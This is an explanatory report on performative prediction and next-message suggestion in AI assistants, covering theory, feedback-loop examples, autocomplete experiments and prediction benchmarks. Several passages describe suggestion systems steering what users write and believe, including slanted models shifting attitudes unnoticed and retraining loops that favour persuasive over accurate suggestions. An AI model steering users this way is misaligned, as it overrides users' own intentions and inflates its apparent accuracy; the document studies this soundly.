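Most theory in machine learning assumes that a model's predictions leave the data unchanged. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, dropped this assumption and founded the field that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner survey. They write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that arise once the model is in use. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on a case z, its performative risk is its average error on the data that it brings about:

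PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower error on the data that the current model produced. The two conditions differ because another model would produce different data if it were in use.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In a simplified numerical version, the coin lands heads 65 percent of the time if the forecast is 50 percent, and every 10 points added to the forecast add 2.5 points to the chance of heads. The error is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0.

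| Forecast of heads | Actual chance of heads | Average error if the chance stayed at 65% | Change due to influence | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 68.75% | 0.2275 | −0.01125 | 0.21625 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.2300 | −0.0200 | 0.2100 |
| 80% | 72.5% | 0.2500 | −0.0450 | 0.2050 |

A forecast of 65 percent best describes the coin without the forecast's influence. The stable forecast is 70 percent because, like the announcement of 0.4, it comes true exactly: announcing it makes the chance of heads 70 percent. The optimal forecast is 80 percent, although it overstates the chance of heads both with and without its influence. It has the lowest total error because it moves the chance of heads furthest from 50 percent, which makes the flip easier to predict.

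In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, the column with the chance held at 65 percent measures learning, and the column for influence measures steering. Moving the prediction from 65 to 80 percent raises the learning part by 0.0225 and lowers the steering part by 0.03375, so the total falls. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, call accuracy "a paradoxical notion" in such situations.

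A company can check whether its model is stable using only its current data, by retraining the model and seeing whether the new version does better. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain that checking optimality is much harder, because it requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data that model would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data they produce never contradict them.

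### Calibration is always possible but may not be enough

Forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply. For example, it should rain on 70 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast of rain. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that an algorithm can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, however people respond to them. Unlike the 1954 result, this one doesn't require people's response to be continuous, and the forecaster doesn't have to know the response in advance.

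The proof treats forecasting as a repeated game against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. Algorithms that stay calibrated against any such opponent already existed. They also work for people who merely react to predictions, who can't be harder to stay calibrated against than an opponent trying to make the forecasts wrong. One of these algorithms adds up past errors, giving more weight to those from similar situations and similar forecasts. If low forecasts have been too low and high forecasts too high, it searches for a value in between where the errors cancel out, and forecasts it. After n rounds, Perdomo's final predictor makes each forecast with one of the n earlier prediction rules, picked at random. For suitable algorithms, the remaining calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many rounds roughly halve it.

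Calibration here means passing a chosen set of statistical tests, which can include tests for particular groups of people. Choosing randomly between 49 and 51 percent is a small example of how a forecaster can pass them. The proof also requires that predictions change only the outcomes, not the information the predictor starts from. Conversations break this condition because a suggestion the user accepts becomes part of the conversation used for the next prediction.

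Perdomo then shows that a calibrated predictor can be about as inaccurate as possible. Suppose an event happens 1 percentage point more often than forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or less, and 1 point less often if the forecast is higher. A predictor that chooses at random between 50 percent and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, but its average squared error is about 0.25, the same as forecasting 50 percent for a fair coin flip. Forecasting 0 percent makes the event happen 1 percent of the time, and forecasting 100 percent makes it happen 99 percent of the time, so either forecast has an average squared error of only 0.01.

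Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should sometimes steer the outcome. This follows if the only aim is a low error, but forecasts of 0 and 100 percent that make themselves true score equally well, even though they bring about opposite results. Which result is better depends on whether the event is desirable, like a cure, or harmful, like a bankruptcy. By the same standard, an assistant that got all its users to type "continue" after every answer would be an excellent predictor of their messages. Kim and Perdomo note that the measure of error can instead reward good outcomes, but then someone has to decide which outcomes are good.

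### Choosing between two messages

A program can steer its users without planning to if it chooses suggestions by how often users send them when shown. Suppose that after a certain kind of answer, 30 percent of users with an empty message box would send message A and 20 percent would send message B. Showing A leads 10 percent of the users who wouldn't otherwise have sent it to do so. For B, the figure is 30 percent, perhaps because B is shorter or reminds people of a step they tend to forget. Assume also that showing a message never deters anyone who would have sent it anyway.

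If h is the hidden accuracy and w the share of other users whom the message wins over, then:

displayed accuracy = h + (1 − h) × w

Displayed accuracy is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.37 for A and 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44 for B. A is the better forecast by 10 percentage points, but B scores 7 points higher when shown, so a system that maximises displayed accuracy picks B. B would still score higher if showing it led only 22 percent of the other users to send it.

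B may still be the more useful suggestion, especially if it is a step people forget. But the score of 0.44 doesn't show this, because a message that users accept for being short and plausible, and later regret, could have the same score.

### How retraining can make it worse

Suppose the company trains its next model on what users send, and that in 1,000 such turns, 500 users would send a wide variety of other messages if the box were empty. Suppose also that each displayed message leads the same share of users to send it instead, whatever they would otherwise have sent.

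| The box shows | Users who send A | Users who send B | Users who send something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| A | 370 | 180 | 450 |
| B | 210 | 440 | 350 |

If the current model shows A, then A is the most common message in its records, and a new model that learns to show the most common message will show A again. The same is true of B. Both choices are stable, so this kind of retraining never switches from one to the other. B is also optimal if the goal is displayed accuracy.

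A company can move from A to B by testing both and keeping the one with the higher displayed accuracy. Its records will then seem to confirm the choice, because B appears more than twice as often as A, even though users with an empty box would send A more often. Like whoever started the rumour about Merton's bank, the company has helped cause the outcome that seems to prove its prediction right.

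Training only on accepted suggestions can produce the same shift without any deliberate switch. Assume that everyone who sends the displayed message does so by accepting it, and that each new model suggests messages in the same proportions as in its training data.

1. The program shows A in 1,000 turns and B in another 1,000. Users accept A 370 times and B 440 times.
2. The company trains a new model on these 810 accepted suggestions. It suggests B 54 percent of the time and A 46 percent.
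3. In the next 2,000 turns, the new model shows B about 1,086 times and A about 914 times. Users accept 478 of the B suggestions and 338 of the A suggestions.
4. The company retrains again, and the next model suggests B 59 percent of the time.

Each round multiplies the ratio of B to A by 0.44/0.37, or about 1.19, so the ratio doubles every four rounds. B makes up 80 percent of suggestions after eight rounds and 97 percent after twenty, although users' preferences haven't changed. In every 1,000 turns where the box shows B, 210 users ignore it and type A, but their messages never enter the training data.

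The same loop would favour A, the better forecast, if showing a message had no effect. The ratio of A to B would then grow by a factor of 0.30/0.20, or 1.5, each round. The loop would also favour A if both messages persuaded the same share w of other users. Displayed accuracy would then equal w + (1 − w) × h, where h is hidden accuracy, so A would still score higher as long as w was below 1. The loop favours the worse forecast only when that forecast is persuasive enough to overtake the better one.

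Some products may not have this loop. Claude Code and Qwen Code use a general language model to generate each suggestion, so they have the loop only if accepted suggestions help to train that model or to choose between versions of its instructions.

Another way to avoid the problem is to train only on messages from turns with an empty box. These contain 300 As for every 200 Bs, whatever the program shows in other turns, so the new model picks A. This assumes that earlier suggestions leave no habits behind. Perdomo and colleagues make a similar assumption in their basic framework, that using the same model always produces the same data, regardless of what came before. The assumption can fail, as Mark Wilson's gradual change from "hey" to "hi" suggests. If users start sending B out of habit, it becomes more common in turns with an empty box too, which makes B a better forecast than it used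 to be, but only because the program kept showing it.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if people respond weakly enough, specifically if ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how much the data change when the model changes, γ measures how strongly the error curves upwards around its lowest point, and β limits how fast the slope of the error changes as the model or the data change. When the model predicts a single number and the error is squared, γ and β are equal, so ε must be less than 1. In the example where announcing x leads a share of 0.2 + 0.5x of people to act, ε is 0.5, so each new announcement halves the remaining distance to 0.4.

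This guarantee doesn't apply to a box that shows only the top message, because a tiny change in the model can switch the suggestion from A to B and change what hundreds of users send. A model can also settle without forecasting well, for example by always showing B.

If people tend to do the opposite of what a model predicts, retraining may never settle. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe a hospital model that flags patients likely to need readmission, which leads to follow-up care that prevents the readmission. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme case in which the outcome is 0 if the forecast is above one half and 1 if it is below. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever. Something similar could happen in a message box if users grew tired of seeing "run the tests" after every answer and stopped sending it. A retrained model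 would drop the suggestion, users would go back to typing it, and the next model would start showing it again.

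## Experiments on whether shown suggestions change what people write

In theory, a prediction can make itself true whenever people respond to it. Experiments on writing tools measure how strongly people respond by comparing what they write with and without suggestions. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) asked 109 people to caption 12 photographs on their own touchscreen devices. Each person wrote four captions with each of three keyboards. One keyboard always showed three suggested words above the keys, and one never showed any. The third showed them only when its language model's confidence passed a cut-off, which was chosen so that suggestions would appear about half the time.

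The researchers called a word predictable if it was among the model's top three guesses before the writer typed its first letter. They applied this test to every caption, including those written with the keyboard that showed no suggestions, where writers couldn't see the model's guesses.

| Keyboard | Predictable words per caption | Unpredictable words per caption | Total words | Average share predictable |
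|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never shows suggestions | 7.93 | 6.69 | 14.62 | 55% |
| Shows only confident suggestions | 7.53 | 5.83 | 13.36 | 57% |
| Always shows suggestions | 8.31 | 5.55 | 13.86 | 61% |

Constant suggestions raised the share of predictable words by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 3 to 8 points). This resembles a display effect, but the two shares cover different sets of predictions, because picking a different word changes the rest of the sentence and the predictions made for it.

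The captions became more predictable mainly because people left words out. With constant suggestions, they used 1.14 fewer unpredictable words than with none. They also used 0.38 more predictable words, but that difference could be chance. Arnold and colleagues propose two explanations. Someone about to type "green tennis court" may see "tennis" suggested, tap it and leave out "green". Or someone who would have written "hitter" may write "man" because it is suggested. An exploratory analysis fits the first explanation, since captions written with constant suggestions had fewer adjectives, including fewer colour words.

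Hiding the less confident suggestions did not clearly restore the missing unpredictable words, since the difference between 5.83 and 5.55 such words is small enough to be due to chance. A product that shows fewer suggestions may therefore still have much of the same influence, especially if it keeps the ones people are most likely to accept.

The keyboard's model had learned from image captions, so it was unusually good at predicting this kind of text. Participants had little time to get used to each keyboard. During practice, the program encouraged 48 people who had ignored the suggestions to try again, which may have led them to think that the researchers cared about suggestions. Arnold and colleagues don't claim that commercial keyboards have effects of this size.

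### Suggestions with a slant

The caption keyboard offered the most likely words, but other experiments deliberately slanted the suggestions, which makes any influence easier to detect. In a doctoral dissertation, Arnold (2020) reports that people wrote more positive content in restaurant reviews when phrase suggestions leaned positive. As Arnold and colleagues point out, the review experiment had no condition without suggestions. It therefore shows that the slant of the suggestions matters, but not how far either slant moves people from what they would have written alone. The dissertation also reports that phrase suggestions made writing more predictable than single-word suggestions did.

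In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 participants to write a short statement on whether social media is good or bad for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model that the researchers had set to argue for one side. A separate group of 500 people judged the opinions in the statements, and the writers answered a survey afterwards. The suggestions shifted both what people wrote and what they later said they believed. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), most participants did not notice that the assistant was biased, and the researchers also found an influence with a different topic.

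In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) went back to the recordings of 1,291 of these sessions to see which ideas the writers had taken up. They sorted suggestions and essays into 20 topics. In the group with the critical assistant, 18.6 percent of the suggestions and 14.5 percent of the final text were about addiction and distraction. Writers with the positive assistant wrote more about global connections and about friends and family. The assistants were randomly assigned, so the differences between the groups' essays are good evidence that the assistants influenced what people wrote. Writers with either assistant covered a narrower range of topics than those who wrote alone.

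Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed with two experiments on attitudes, published in 2026. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote without help. Another saw suggested phrases of about 24 words from a model set to favour testing, and could accept them with the Tab key. A third read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, the autocomplete group's attitudes ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than those of the group that wrote without help. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

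In the second experiment, the researchers measured the attitudes of 1,097 people weeks in advance, then assigned each person one of four topics, such as the death penalty or fracking. The attitudes of people who wrote with autocomplete moved towards the model's side, while those of the control group did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that "nothing helped". About three-quarters of the participants who were given suggestions thought they were "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

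These results come from a survey people answered soon after writing, so they don't show how often people wrote what the model had suggested, or whether the new attitudes lasted.

A change in wording can also affect later decisions. University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid and liked* describes an experiment in which people used AI suggestions to write evaluations of a job candidate called John or Jennifer. They offered Jennifer a significantly lower salary than John when the suggestions were neutral or stressed warmth, but the gap largely disappeared when the suggestions stressed confidence and analytical ability. So a user who accepts slightly different words in a suggested message may later make different requests, even if the first request seemed the same.

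Suggestions can also make people write more like one another. eWeek's *AI Writing Assistants Guilty of 'Cultural Stereotyping and Language Homogenization'* reports on a Cornell University study of 118 people from the United States and India. Participants who used an AI assistant wrote more similar texts than those who didn't. Indian participants spent more time editing the suggestions to fit their own culture, which used up part of the time the assistant had saved them.

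### Ignored and resisted suggestions

People can read a suggestion without accepting it, so acceptance rates may not reflect all of its influence. In Williams-Ceci's first experiment, about 30 percent of the people with autocomplete accepted none of the suggested words, yet Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison, because people sorted themselves into this group after seeing the suggestions. They may differ from the average person who wrote alone, just as the survivors in Rubin's two groups of patients differed from each other. For example, people who already favoured standardised tests may have had arguments ready and not needed help.

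Bhat and colleagues looked for the same effect in the text. The odds that an essay covered a topic were 3.97 times as high if the writer saw at least one suggestion on it. When the researchers counted only the words that writers typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. Each further suggestion on a topic was associated with about two more self-typed words on it.

Some of this association probably comes from the model correctly predicting what people were already going to write. The model based its suggestions on the text so far, so a writer who had already started on addiction would get more suggestions about addiction and would also write more about it. Bhat and colleagues say their work is "not strictly causal". A better test would show suggestions but disable the key that accepts them, so that any change in the text had to come from reading them. The fixed list in Williams-Ceci's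 experiment is close to this, but people read it before they started writing, and the reported outcome is their attitudes rather than their writing.

Interviews suggest how reading a suggestion could change what people write even when they don't accept it. Bhat and colleagues asked 19 people to write with an assistant that gave slanted suggestions, then talked them through a replay of the session. One participant disliked the assistant's praise of social media and began to argue against it. Another said that a suggestion "made me want to push back at it". Both rejected the suggested opinion but wrote about its topic. Similarly, a user who hadn't thought about committing might see "commit this" in a message box and write "don't commit yet, the names are wrong". The prediction would be wrong and no acceptance would be logged, but the user would still be responding to the suggestion.

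Three of the 19 participants found the assistant mainly intrusive. Suggestions appeared only after a pause, so one of the three, a trained writer, typed fast to prevent them. Other people accepted a suggestion and then reworded it. One felt that using the text unchanged would be "copying", and described the result as the same ideas "just written differently". Rewording of this kind lowers exact matches without lowering intent matches.

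Participants in the caption experiment showed little resistance to the suggestions. Everyone used at least one, though nobody accepted them all. Most people also liked having them. When asked which keyboard had helped most with accuracy, detail and speed, participants chose the one with constant suggestions 206 times and the one with none 20 times. But suggestions saved less time for people who normally typed faster, and some of the fastest typists wrote more slowly with suggestions on the screen, so fast typists have a practical reason to ignore them.

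People may resist a tool more when it comments on what they have already written. Penn State's *Prompt coaching tool raises user awareness* describes a program that warned people about possible bias in their requests to an image generator and suggested changes. Participants found it less helpful and more frustrating than the comparison versions. Some resented getting "a slap on the wrist", and the tool also warned about a request for "a cute toad". Users would probably resent a next-message prediction less, because it contains no such criticism and they can dismiss it by typing.

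### Effort, anchoring, reminders and advice

Suppose the box shows "run the tests" to a programmer who would otherwise have asked to see the changes. The programmer might send the suggestion because pressing Tab takes less effort than typing. The suggestion might also act as an anchor, so that the programmer adjusts it, perhaps to "run the tests for the parser", without considering a different request. It might remind the programmer to run tests they had meant to run but forgotten. Or the programmer might take it as advice, assuming that the assistant knows what should come next.

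A suggestion that serves as a reminder helps people do something they already wanted to do, while one that saves effort can lead them to settle for something they wanted less. A suggestion taken as advice is only as good as the program's assessment of the options, and a program that predicts likely messages may not assess which message is best.

Effort clearly plays a part. One person Bhat and colleagues interviewed said that writing took more effort than reading a suggestion and deciding whether to agree with it. But the median writer with an assistant took about 25 percent of the essay from it and finished only about 10 percent sooner than the median writer without one. Reading and judging the suggestions used up much of the time saved on typing.

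Arnold and colleagues argue that effort can't fully explain their results. People wrote their longest captions on the keyboard without suggestions, where they had to type every letter. If they had only wanted to press as few keys as possible, those captions should have been the shortest. This rules out the idea that people simply minimise total effort, but they may still respond to relative effort. When "tennis" takes one tap and "green" takes five, leaving out "green" is more tempting than when every word has to be typed.

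In the experiment on social media, too, haste did not fully explain the suggestions' influence. AIhub reports that even people who spent several minutes on their paragraphs wrote heavily influenced statements. However, they may have been slow because they read the suggestions carefully, which would give anchoring and advice more time to influence them.

The fixed list of arguments helps separate the routes. Like autocomplete, it could remind people of a point or give them advice, but it saved them no typing. Autocomplete had the stronger effect, so reminders and advice from reading the arguments once can't explain its whole effect. The rest could come from saved effort or from anchoring, since autocomplete showed people the arguments while they were forming their sentences. It could also come from repetition, because the suggestions kept appearing.

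The failure of the warnings is evidence against the idea that people mainly took the suggestions as advice from a source they trusted. If they had, learning that the source was biased should have made them follow the suggestions less. But someone can distrust a source and still find its argument convincing. One interview participant had planned to write mostly about the good side of social media but accepted several critical suggestions, explaining that "they weren't wrong". Other participants treated the assistant as an authority. One thought it sounded like someone who had researched the topic, and eventually started pressing Tab without reading to the end of the sentence.

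None of these experiments separates anchoring from reminders, although the interviews contain apparent cases of both. One person started to think less about the advantages of social media after a suggestion about its drawbacks, which looks like anchoring. Another would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the assistant. This is close to a reminder, but strictly a reminder brings back an intention the person already had, and this person may never have intended to write about those topics.

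Asking users what they plan to send before showing them a suggestion would help establish whether the suggestion changed their message. If a programmer has already written down "run the tests", a suggestion to run them can't be a reminder. If the programmer writes down "show me the changes" but sends "run the tests" after seeing it suggested, the suggestion probably changed the request. Science News reports that Naaman takes a similar precaution when writing, putting down his own thoughts before asking AI for help. However, stating a plan can change what people do, so asking the question could affect an experiment's results.

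### When people predict their own behaviour

The psychologist Steven Sherman showed in *On the Self-Erasing Nature of Errors of Prediction* (1980) that predicting a behavior can make people more likely to do it. In one experiment, callers asked people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. About 48 percent predicted that they would. When someone later called to ask for their help, about 31 percent agreed. In a comparison group that had made no prediction, about 4 percent agreed.

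The predictions were badly wrong as forecasts of what people would have done without making a prediction. The predicted rate was 48 percent, and the actual rate was 4 percent. Making a prediction raised the actual rate to 31 percent, which reduced the error from 44 points to 17. This is why Sherman called such errors self-erasing. An analyst who saw only the people who had made predictions would think them moderately overconfident and would miss most of the error.

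The experiment also isolates an influence that doesn't depend on saving effort, since volunteering took three hours whether or not people had predicted they would do it. Those who made the prediction had told a caller what kind of person they were, and refusing later would have contradicted that.

A machine's prediction lacks this pressure at first, because a user who ignores the suggestion "run the tests" contradicts the program, not themselves. People also tend to predict that they will do admirable things, while the suggestions in a message box are mostly routine. Unlike Sherman's calls, though, these suggestions make the predicted action easier and appear at the moment of choice.

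Once the user accepts the text, the two cases become more alike. One writer Bhat and colleagues interviewed accepted a generic sentence about social media, then added a personal story to explain "'why' I said it". The model had produced the sentence, but the writer now treated it as their own statement. Similarly, a programmer who accepts "rewrite this in Rust" might spend the next few messages pursuing a plan that began as the model's guess.

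### Experiments with whole prompts

Most of this evidence is about text that people write for other people, but a few studies have looked at complete suggested messages to a chatbot. In the closest of these, *PromptHelper*, Kim, Teleki and Caverlee (2026) built a panel that suggests follow-up prompts based on the user's last message and the chatbot's answer. Each of 32 people completed four ten-minute writing tasks, two creative and two academic, with the panel available for one task of each kind.

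Participants rated their ability to explore ideas higher when they had the panel. They also felt better able to express themselves, although this difference was clear only in the academic tasks. Ratings of mental demand, effort and usability did not differ significantly. Most said they changed the suggested prompts or used them as inspiration, while one reported copying them word for word.

These ratings of participants' experience don't show whether the prompts they sent became more like the suggestions. Kim and colleagues could have tested this by recording hidden suggestions in the tasks without the panel, for comparison. The result would still not apply directly to next-message prediction, because users had to open the panel themselves and it showed several prompts that the program had deliberately varied. Some prompts contained alternatives in brackets to encourage editing. This design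 aims to widen the user's choice, so the list will include many prompts that the user would have been unlikely to send.

Even so, one participant's comment applies well to displayed predictions. This person let the panel lead the conversation to see how closely it would match their own thoughts. It suggested different ideas, which made them reconsider some of their views. Another participant said that examples of prompts made the next step "feel more obvious". A step can feel obvious because the suggestion matches what the user already wanted or because the user has just read it, and the user may not be able to tell which.

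*A cross-domain study on the user experience of ChatGPT* also varied whether people received prompts. Its 100 participants used ChatGPT to get recommendations, for example of books or jobs, and those who received prompts found the system easier to use and more transparent. This suggests that users may welcome suggested messages and so have a reason to keep the feature on. But this finding is also about users' experience, so it doesn't show how much seeing suggestions changes what people write.

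### From essays and captions to the message box

The caption experiment supports the expectation that showing people likely text makes their writing match it more often. But its 6-point figure can't be used as an estimate for next-message prediction, because it refers to single words with three guesses each. The half-point shift in attitudes is even less applicable, because it came from suggestions that argued for one side of a public issue, whereas a message box normally offers what the program predicts the user is likely to want.

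Users of a coding assistant also have more at stake than the participants in the essay experiments, who wrote on a topic the researchers had chosen and lost little by writing a sentence they only half agreed with. A programmer who sends the wrong request has to wait while the assistant does unwanted work, and may then have to undo it. This should make programmers harder to sway about what they ask for.

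Users may still be easy to sway about the order of their requests. Suppose a programmer intends both to look at the changes and to run the tests. If the box shows "run the tests", the programmer loses nothing by sending that first. The prediction then matches, though it would have missed if the box had been empty. The programmer makes the same two requests either way. Measuring the effect of the display one turn at a time would count this as influence, while comparing whole sessions would show almost none.

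Suggestions probably influence users more when the message box is empty. In the essay experiments, suggestions appeared after a pause of about two seconds, and several interviewees said the text interrupted them while they were still forming a thought. A next-message prediction can appear before the user has typed anything. Bhat and colleagues recommend showing suggestions at the cursor when the writer's direction is already clear, and moving those that might change the topic to a less prominent place, such as a sidebar. By this standard, grey text suits a user who has asked for a fix, a test and a commit and is waiting for the second step, but is less suitable for a user with an open question. Some users, though, decide on their next message while the assistant is still working, before a suggestion can influence them.

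A user who is shown a complete request also accepts or rejects more text in a single decision. *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (Arnold and Kim, 2025) describes this with an amplification ratio, which divides the information in the system's output by the information in the user's input. Pressing Tab or not is a choice between two options, so it carries at most one bit. If the program could have filled the box with any of 1,000 equally likely messages, its output carries about ten bits, and the ratio is at least about ten. Someone who builds the same message from single-word suggestions chooses at every word, so they have more chances to write something different.

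Some writers in the interviews also saw the single suggested sentence as a default to keep unless they objected to it. Bhat and colleagues suggest offering alternatives so that people notice they have a choice. Next-message features show only one message, the arrangement most likely to feel like a default.

Finally, the caption writers' habit of leaving out details may do more harm in a message box. A caption is still reasonable without the word "green", but a programmer who accepts "run the tests" instead of typing "run the tests, but skip the slow ones" has given the assistant a different instruction. Under a loose rule for intent matches, an analyst might count the prediction as correct whether the programmer typed the full message or accepted the shorter one, and so miss that the suggestion had removed the part about the slow tests.

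## Tests of predictions the user never saw

Researchers use recorded conversations to test how well a model can predict a user's next message. They cut a conversation off after one of the assistant's answers, ask the model to guess the next message, and compare the guess with what the user sent. The user wrote that message before the model made its guess, so the guess can't have influenced it.

The match rate in such an offline test is therefore an estimate of hidden accuracy, but only for the kinds of turn in the test. Most tests leave out turns in which the user sent nothing, while hidden accuracy counts those turns as misses.

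### Guessing the next edit

Kikuta (2026), in *Edit Recommendation*, built EditRecBench, a benchmark of 1,136 test cases in which the user's next message asks for a change to something the assistant has just produced, such as code, a document or a list. The cases come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, gathered the conversations by offering free access to the models to people who agreed to have their conversations published.

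Each model makes five guesses, with the most likely first. Another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, judges them by splitting the user's real request into requirements, each specifying a change to part of the answer. For example, "Use Australian addresses, remove the numbering and give me 100 entries" contains three requirements. A guess matches if it asks for all the requirements, in any words, which makes this a form of intent match. The guess may also ask for more if nothing in it conflicts with the real request. For example, the judge accepted "Just give me the interface without the comments, example, or explanation" as a match for "remove comments".

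This rule penalizes a guess more for leaving out details than for adding them. If a user wrote "run the tests, but skip the slow ones", the guess "run the tests" would be a miss. If the user wrote only "run the tests", the longer version would probably count as a correct guess, although it would make the assistant do something different.

| Source of the guesses | Match with one guess | Match with five | Five guesses, request without new information | Five guesses, request with new information |
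|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 28% | 47% | 57% | 18% |
| gpt-6-luna | 24% | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14% | 26% | 33% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 10% | 13% | 1% |
| Five popular stock requests | 6% | 17% | 20% | 9% |
| Guesses made for another conversation | 1% | 2% | 3% | 0% |
| All predictors pooled | 40% | 61% | 70% | 30% |

The best model, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, matched 28 percent of requests with its first guess and 47 percent with five guesses. A program that ignores the conversation and always guesses the same five stock requests, such as "Make it shorter and more concise", matched 17 percent. Kikuta picked those five for how often they matched in 400 training cases. Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, did worse than this program.

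The judge seems reliable enough for these comparisons. It rarely counted guesses written for an unrelated conversation as matches, and one person who checked 100 of its decisions agreed with 93. It made errors in both directions, and if the same error rates apply to gpt-6.1-sol, the errors nearly cancel out. Correcting for them changes its 47 percent to about 46.

At least one predictor matched the request in 61 percent of cases. Kikuta calls this the empirical ceiling. A better model could exceed it, but nobody knows by how much. It is also a high standard for a single model, because it combines five guesses from each of eight models, or 40 guesses per case.

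Many misses occur because the user adds something that the conversation doesn't contain. In one case, the assistant had polished an email asking for a training session, and the user then wanted to add that the session could take place during the team's regular Monday meeting. With five guesses, gpt-6.1-sol matched 18 percent of requests that added new information and 57 percent of those that didn't. The overall rate of 47 percent implies that about a quarter of the requests added new information. Detailed requests were also harder to predict. The model matched 66 percent of requests with one requirement, but only 13 percent of those with three or more.

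For a message box that shows one suggestion, the right comparison is the 28 percent figure, not the 47. Even 28 percent is too high for ordinary use, because Kikuta's instructions to the model state that the next message asks for a revision, information a real product doesn't have. If 40 percent of a user's messages were edit requests, a model that always guessed an edit, with the same success rate on those requests, would match 0.40 × 28, or about 11 percent of all messages.

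Kikuta kept a request only if a language model identified the same one in three separate readings of the conversation. This favours clear requests, so the test may be easier than one using a random sample of edit requests.

### Holding back the weaker guesses

Since some requests are hard to predict, Kikuta proposes showing suggestions only when they are likely to match. A second model, which Kikuta calls a gate, reads the conversation and the five guesses and estimates the probability that one of them is right. If the estimate is below a chosen threshold, the program shows nothing. Kikuta trained the gate on 40,711 sets of guesses that the judge had marked.

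At one threshold, the gate raised gpt-6.1-sol's five-guess match rate from 47 to 62 percent and reduced the number of suggestions shown by 72 percent.

| | Lists of guesses shown | Lists with a match | Lists without a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 100 | 47 | 53 |
| Gate | 28 | 17 | 11 |

The user would see 42 fewer useless lists but lose 30 useful ones. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much a wrong suggestion annoys people compared with how much a right one helps. Kikuta did not test this with users.

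The gate increases the match rate without improving the guesses. A company could therefore report higher accuracy for the same predictor by showing fewer of its guesses. To compare two products, we need to know how often each one shows a suggestion as well as how often the suggestion matches.

The gate is also often wrong. Given one list with a match and one without, it scores the list with the match higher 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A gate given only the conversation did so 55 percent of the time, so the program has to make its guesses before it can decide whether to show them. With gpt-6-luna, five guesses take a median of 4 seconds and the gate adds 0.43 seconds, so some users will have started typing by then.

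A product with such a gate automatically produces hidden predictions, but they can't replace a random holdout. The gate hides the guesses rated unlikely to match, so their match rate would underestimate how accurate predictions would be overall if users saw none of them.

### Guessing any next message

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OnePred*, set a broader task in which the next message can be a question, a correction or a request of any kind. Their benchmark, NQP-Bench (for "next-query prediction"), has three test sets, with 2,354 conversations from WildChat, 1,947 from ShareChat and 2,212 from the private logs of a commercial assistant. ShareChat is a collection of conversations that users of five chatbots made public through share links.

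Three language models rate each guess from 1 to 5. Chen and colleagues convert the majority rating, s, to a score from 0 to 100 with the formula (s − 1)/4 × 100. The last column of the table shows the ratings for their best result on the WildChat test set, an average score of 50.72.

| Rating | Meaning | Score | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Same core intent, equivalent phrasing | 100 | 16% |
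| 4 | Same intent, different phrasing | 75 | 22% |
| 3 | Same topic, different specific question | 50 | 25% |
| 2 | Same domain, different direction | 25 | 22% |
| 1 | No meaningful connection | 0 | 15% |

Only ratings of 4 and 5 are intent matches, and together they make up 38 percent of cases, so a score near 50 does not mean that half the guesses were right. A model that always guessed the right topic but the wrong question would also score 50, with no intent matches.

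The model also makes three guesses per case, and only the best one counts. When Chen and colleagues asked for a single guess, the average fell only slightly, to 49.15. In EditRecBench, by contrast, gpt-6.1-sol's match rate was 41 percent with three guesses and 28 percent with one. Partial credit may explain part of the difference between these two drops, because a first guess on the right topic earns 50 points, so the other two guesses can add less.

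The OnePred method produced the best result. After each exchange, the model updates a note of up to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) about what the user seems to be pursuing. It then predicts the next message from this note and the latest exchange, without rereading the rest of the conversation. In one 13-turn conversation, the user asked about protein in food, health conditions, recipes and finally collagen in the skin. The note recorded this sequence, and the model predicted "What foods are best for increasing collagen production?", which was almost exactly what the user had asked.

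OnePred scored 50.72 on the WildChat test set using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 48.81 when the model read the whole conversation and 45.53 when it read only the latest exchange. So the latest exchange alone was enough for most of what the model could predict. The greater advantage of OnePred's note is that it reduces the input, which by the 14th turn is about 1/22 as long as the whole conversation.

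### Keeping only the predictable messages

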